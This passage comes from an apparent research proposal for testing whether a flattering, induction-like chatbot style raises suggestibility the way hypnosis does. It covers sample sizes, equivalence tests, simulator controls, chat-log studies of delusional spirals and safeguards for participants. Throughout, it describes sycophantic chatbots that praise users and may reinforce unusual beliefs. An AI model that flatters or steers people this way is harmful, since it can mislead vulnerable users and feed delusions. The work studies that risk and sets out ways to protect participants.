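The people in these studies were outsiders, who may notice flattery more easily than the person receiving it. Participants in the proposed experiment should therefore rate their own conversations after completing all the other measures, and independent readers should rate the transcripts.

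Software could rate the transcripts more cheaply, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Rehani and colleagues had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and all three separated the two kinds of chatbot by more than four standard deviations. But on excitement, human readers' ratings of the two kinds differed by only about half a standard deviation, while the models' ratings differed by more than 3.5. The models may have classified a chatbot as sycophantic and then given it high scores on everything. They could sort thousands of transcripts, but people should rate at least a sample.

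### Expectations and pretending

Just before the recorded suggestions, participants say how strongly they expect to respond and whether they expect the responses to happen by themselves. The researchers can't assume that the label has changed these expectations, because attempts to change expectations can fail. *Reply to: No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* reports that instructions meant to change what people expected to feel during the illusion didn't work. In this illusion, an experimenter strokes a rubber hand and the participant's hidden hand at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs.

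A control condition can also reveal what result the experimenter hopes for. The usual control for the rubber hand illusion is to stroke the two hands out of time. *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* argues that this comparison is unreliable because participants may expect different things from the two kinds of stroking. Participants might similarly recognize a plain lecture about tides as the control and expect it to have less effect. To check, the researchers can show transcripts to people outside the study and ask them to guess how each participant responded. If these outsiders predict the results accurately, participants could have done so too.

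A separate group talks to the rich chatbot with instructions to pretend that it has hypnotised them, and anyone who fools the researchers gets a bonus. As in Orne's method, these simulators are people who responded poorly to suggestions in the first session. Using a separate group avoids the problem that Franz and colleagues had with people who felt hypnotised while pretending. The simulators must also fake their ratings, because the experiment depends on ratings. If their results match those of real high responders, the researchers can't rule out that the high responders were pretending too.

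### How many people the experiment needs

The researchers first have to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. A real induction raises suggestibility by roughly half a standard deviation, so a chatbot that raised it by 0.2 would have about two-fifths of that effect. Smaller effects would be hard to describe as hypnosis. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

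where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level (two-sided), and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.2,

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392.

Mind Hacks' *power analysis of a typical psychology experiment* (2015) gives a similar figure, around 400, for small effects. Many chatbot experiments so far have had about 50 people per group, which is enough to detect only effects of 0.56 or larger.

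Adjusting for scores from the first session would reduce the number of people required from 392 to about 241. Scores on different scales of open suggestions correlate at about 0.62, so the earlier score should account for 0.62², or 38 per cent, of the variation in the later one. It would be unwise to count on this reduction, because other parts of the analysis need more people.

The researchers also want to know whether suggestible people respond more to the chatbot's suggestion about a warm hand. Some relationship is likely even with the plain chatbot. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* found that people who respond strongly to suggestion also report a stronger rubber hand illusion, although nobody hypnotises them for it. So the useful test is whether the correlation is higher with the rich chatbot. Suppose it rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Fisher's transformation,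 which puts correlations on a scale where their margins of error are nearly constant, turns these into 0.1003 and 0.3095. The number needed in each group is

n = 2 × 7.84 / (0.3095 − 0.1003)² + 3 = 361.

MRC CBU's *Comparing correlations form two separate samples using fisher's transformation in R* provides code that uses the same transformation, so other researchers can easily check the figure or try different correlations.

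Testing whether the label changes the effect of style is much harder, because it means estimating an interaction, the difference between two differences. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that an interaction's margin of error is twice that of a main effect. Detecting an average style effect of 0.2 across both labels takes 784 people, but detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes four times as many, or 3,136. An interaction half that size would take 12,544.

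Psychologists often ignore this problem. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies and found that the typical one had only an 18 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of ordinary size. The proposed experiment could reliably detect an interaction of about 0.27, and anything smaller should be left for later work.

### Making a null result mean something

A small or noisy experiment would often find that the rich chatbot makes no significant difference even if style did matter, so that result alone would not show that style has no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes how to test whether any effect is too small to matter. The researchers choose in advance the smallest effect they care about, here 0.2 in either direction. They then test whether the true effect is below 0.2 and whether it is above −0.2, which is equivalent to checking that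 the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between those limits.

Suppose the rich chatbot's measured effect is 0.05. With 50 people per group, the interval runs from −0.28 to 0.38, so the experiment has settled nothing. With 429 per group, it runs from −0.06 to 0.16, and the researchers can reject any effect as large as 0.2. Lakens gives 429 as the number per group that provides an 80 per cent chance of reaching this conclusion when the true effect is zero:

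n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.2² ≈ 429.

This is slightly more than the other two calculations require, so it sets the size of the four main groups.

| Chat | Called hypnosis? | People |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 429 |
| Rich | No | 429 |
| Plain | Yes | 429 |
| Rich | Yes | 429 |
| Short plain chat, then recorded induction | Yes | 150 |
| Rich, with instructions to pretend | Yes | 100 |
| **Total** | | **1,966** |

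Even a strong effect on a minority may barely change the group average. If high responders make up 12 per cent of each group and the rich chatbot raises their suggestibility by 0.8 standard deviations, the average rises by only about 0.1. The researchers could then conclude from the equivalence test that the style is harmless, even though it strongly affects one person in eight. So they also need to compare high responders separately. With about 51 high responders in each main group, they could detect an effect of 0.55 standard deviations or more. To find smaller effects, they could invite extra high scorers from the first session.

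### What each explanation predicts

The table compares four other explanations with the claim that style works as an induction. "Later suggestions" are the recorded suggestions that follow the chat.

| Explanation | Later suggestions after an unlabelled rich chat | Effect of the label "hypnosis" | Who responds most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style works as an induction | More responses, which feel involuntary | Helps, but isn't necessary | People high in phenomenological control |
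| Expectancy | No change unless the chat raises expectations | Large, with either style | People who expected to respond |
| Dissociation | More responses only if attention gets worse | Small | People high in dissociation |
| Ordinary persuasion | No change | Little or none | People who trust the chatbot |
| Compliance | More passes, but few feel involuntary | More passes, with either style | People high in compliance |

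To test the dissociation account, a random quarter of each group does a short attention task between the chat and the recorded suggestions. The others skip it because the task might disrupt whatever state the chat produced.

The warm-hand suggestion helps separate the effect of a chatbot's words from the effect of its style. If people feel the warmth equally often with both chatbots, and those who are more suggestible feel it more, then a chatbot's words can act as a suggestion but the style adds nothing. If people feel it more with the rich chatbot, the style may be making this suggestion more effective, even if an arm feels no heavier afterwards. Persuasion is unlikely to explain the warmth, because neither chatbot gives a reason why a hand should get warm.

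The hypnosis claim would have its strongest support if involuntary responses increased after the unlabelled rich chat, and increased most among suggestible people, while expectations stayed the same. Simulators should also fail to reproduce the pattern.

The experiment would refute the claim, at least for conversations of this length, if the recorded induction worked as usual but the unlabelled rich chat didn't. The style's effect on later involuntary responses and on the warm-hand score would have to fall within the ±0.2 limits. Among high responders, the results would also have to rule out a rise of half a standard deviation, about what an induction normally produces. It would then be wrong to keep calling the style hypnotic, though persuasion and attachment could still be dangers.

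Style might also matter only when people believe they are being hypnotised. That would fit expectancy theories best, and it would mean that news stories about hypnotic chatbots could help create the effect they describe.

### A study of real conversations

The experiment uses a short chat on a dull subject. To study conversations people care about, researchers could ask several thousand ordinary users to share their chat logs for a year. They would give everyone the Phenomenological Control Scale at the start, to measure their suggestibility before any problems arose.

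Moore and colleagues provide a good model for coding the messages, but their codes leave out the features most like an induction. New codes would cover imagery addressed to "you", vague statements that the user completes, claims that take something for granted, chant-like repetition, and suggestions that something will happen by itself. A language model would apply the codes and people would check a sample, but they should check every message flagged for a rare and serious code. When two members of Moore's team did this, they confirmed 69 of 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 flagged for violent ones. The language model would also need clear examples of role-play, which it can easily misclassify as sincere belief.

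The researchers would then find each message in which a user first states a new belief, and compare the chatbot's messages just before it with its earlier messages to the same user. Comparing each person with themselves removes the influence of stable traits such as absorption. Short weekly questionnaires could ask users whether any recent idea had seemed to come to them on its own, which researchers can't learn from the chat logs.

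Even so, the topic of conversation could easily produce a false result. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's messages are about spirituality, and induction-like language appears in 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that a new belief follows 2 per cent of the spiritual messages and 0.2 per cent of the others, whatever language the chatbot uses. Across the whole log, new beliefs would follow 1.28 per cent of messages with induction-like language and 0.38 per cent of those without it. The language would seem to more than triple the rate of new beliefs, although it had no effect.

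The researchers can compare messages on the same topic, but other confounds are harder to remove. The chatbot may use mystical imagery because the user has just done so. A user who hasn't slept may both write about stranger things and form stranger beliefs. People may also adopt a belief while away from the chatbot and mention it hours later, after several unrelated messages. The researchers could record the time of day and the gaps between messages to estimate roughly how much the user slept, and could adjust for the user's earlier messages.

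Changes to the chatbot itself would provide better evidence. When a company replaces a model, the style changes for many people on the same day, whatever they were talking about. If new beliefs became less common right after the change, mood or sleep would be an unlikely explanation. But the new model would probably also differ in its facts and safety training, so style might not be the reason.

A log study would also provide little evidence about psychosis. If between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 people develop AI psychosis in a year, a study of 5,000 users would include, on average, at most half a case. It would have to focus on milder changes, such as a growing conviction that coincidences have meaning.

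### Protecting the participants

Telling participants the hypothesis beforehand would spoil the experiment, but they can still give meaningful consent. The consent form should state that a chatbot will talk to them in one of several ways, that they may notice unusual sensations, and that the researchers will explain some details only at the end. It should also state that the study may involve hypnosis, because nobody should be hypnotized without agreeing to it. Even a brief mention of hypnosis could raise expectations in the unlabelled groups. Including it in a list of possible activities can limit this effect, and all participants should read the same form.

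Presenting the two sessions as unrelated is a further deception. In the first session, researchers should ask people to agree that the university may link their answers to other studies. After the second, they should explain the connection and let people withdraw all their data. Telling people that a plain chat is hypnosis is also misleading. It would be more honest to say that researchers are studying the conversation as a possible form of hypnosis, but that description would probably have less effect.

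The researchers should exclude anyone who has had psychosis, mania or a dissociative disorder, anyone who scores high on a screening questionnaire for early psychosis, and anyone who has recently gone without sleep. This would barely change the range of suggestibility in the sample. Phenomenological control correlates at only about 0.22 with mild psychosis-like traits, so excluding the top quarter on those traits would lower average suggestibility by about 0.09 standard deviations. The bigger drawback is that the results might not apply to the users people worry about most. If these criteria exclude a quarter of volunteers and others drop out at the rates in Imaizumi and Suzuki's study, about 3,400 people would have to start the first session to leave 1,966 in the second.

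The suggestions should be dull and temporary. Like the SWASH, the experiment leaves out suggestions to dream or return to childhood. The chatbot should never suggest that it is conscious, that the user has a special destiny or that coincidences carry messages. Because language models don't always follow instructions, a second program should check each reply before the participant sees it, and a trained person should be available to stop the conversation. At the end, a recording tells everyone that the suggestions no longer apply and invites them to move their arms and look around the room.

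Debriefing has to cover the praise as well as the hypnosis. Participants who were told for half an hour how perceptive they are should learn that the chatbot would have praised anybody. But an explanation may not undo the effect. Wickless and Kirsch secretly changed the lighting in their experiment, then revealed the trick and tested participants again. Hypnosis and Suggestion reports that the participants' suggestibility was still raised, and that a 1999 study found the same. Researchers should therefore contact participants after a week and again after a month to ask about sleep, unusual beliefs and chatbot use, and should have a clinician ready to help anyone who reports a problem. Repeating the Phenomenological Control Scale would show whether any change in suggestibility had lasted.

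### Half an hour and several months

Some people in Moore and colleagues' study exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over several months. A half-hour experiment can't reproduce that or show whether small effects build up. Suppose each conversation raised suggestibility by 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting this in a single session would take about 157,000 people per group. If the effects accumulated without fading, a hundred conversations would add a full standard deviation, but if each faded overnight, the total would stay near zero. The half-hour experiment would give a null result in both cases.

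The participants also have no reason to want the chatbot's approval. They haven't chosen it, confided in it or given it a name, and it has no memory of their lives. A rise in suggestibility after half an hour wouldn't show that the change lasts until the next day or makes anyone more likely to believe something false.

A longer trial could assign people to a plain or rich chatbot for eight weeks, let them talk about whatever they liked, and test their suggestibility every two weeks. This is feasible, since Velez and colleagues kept people using a custom chatbot for that long. But the researchers couldn't control which facts the chatbots gave, and people who liked the rich chatbot would probably use it more, which would make it hard to separate the effect of style from the effect of time spent. It would also be wrong to keep flattering someone who was starting to lose sleep or lose touch with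 reality. A responsible trial would have to stop at the first signs of a delusional spiral, so it couldn't show what happens when one continues.
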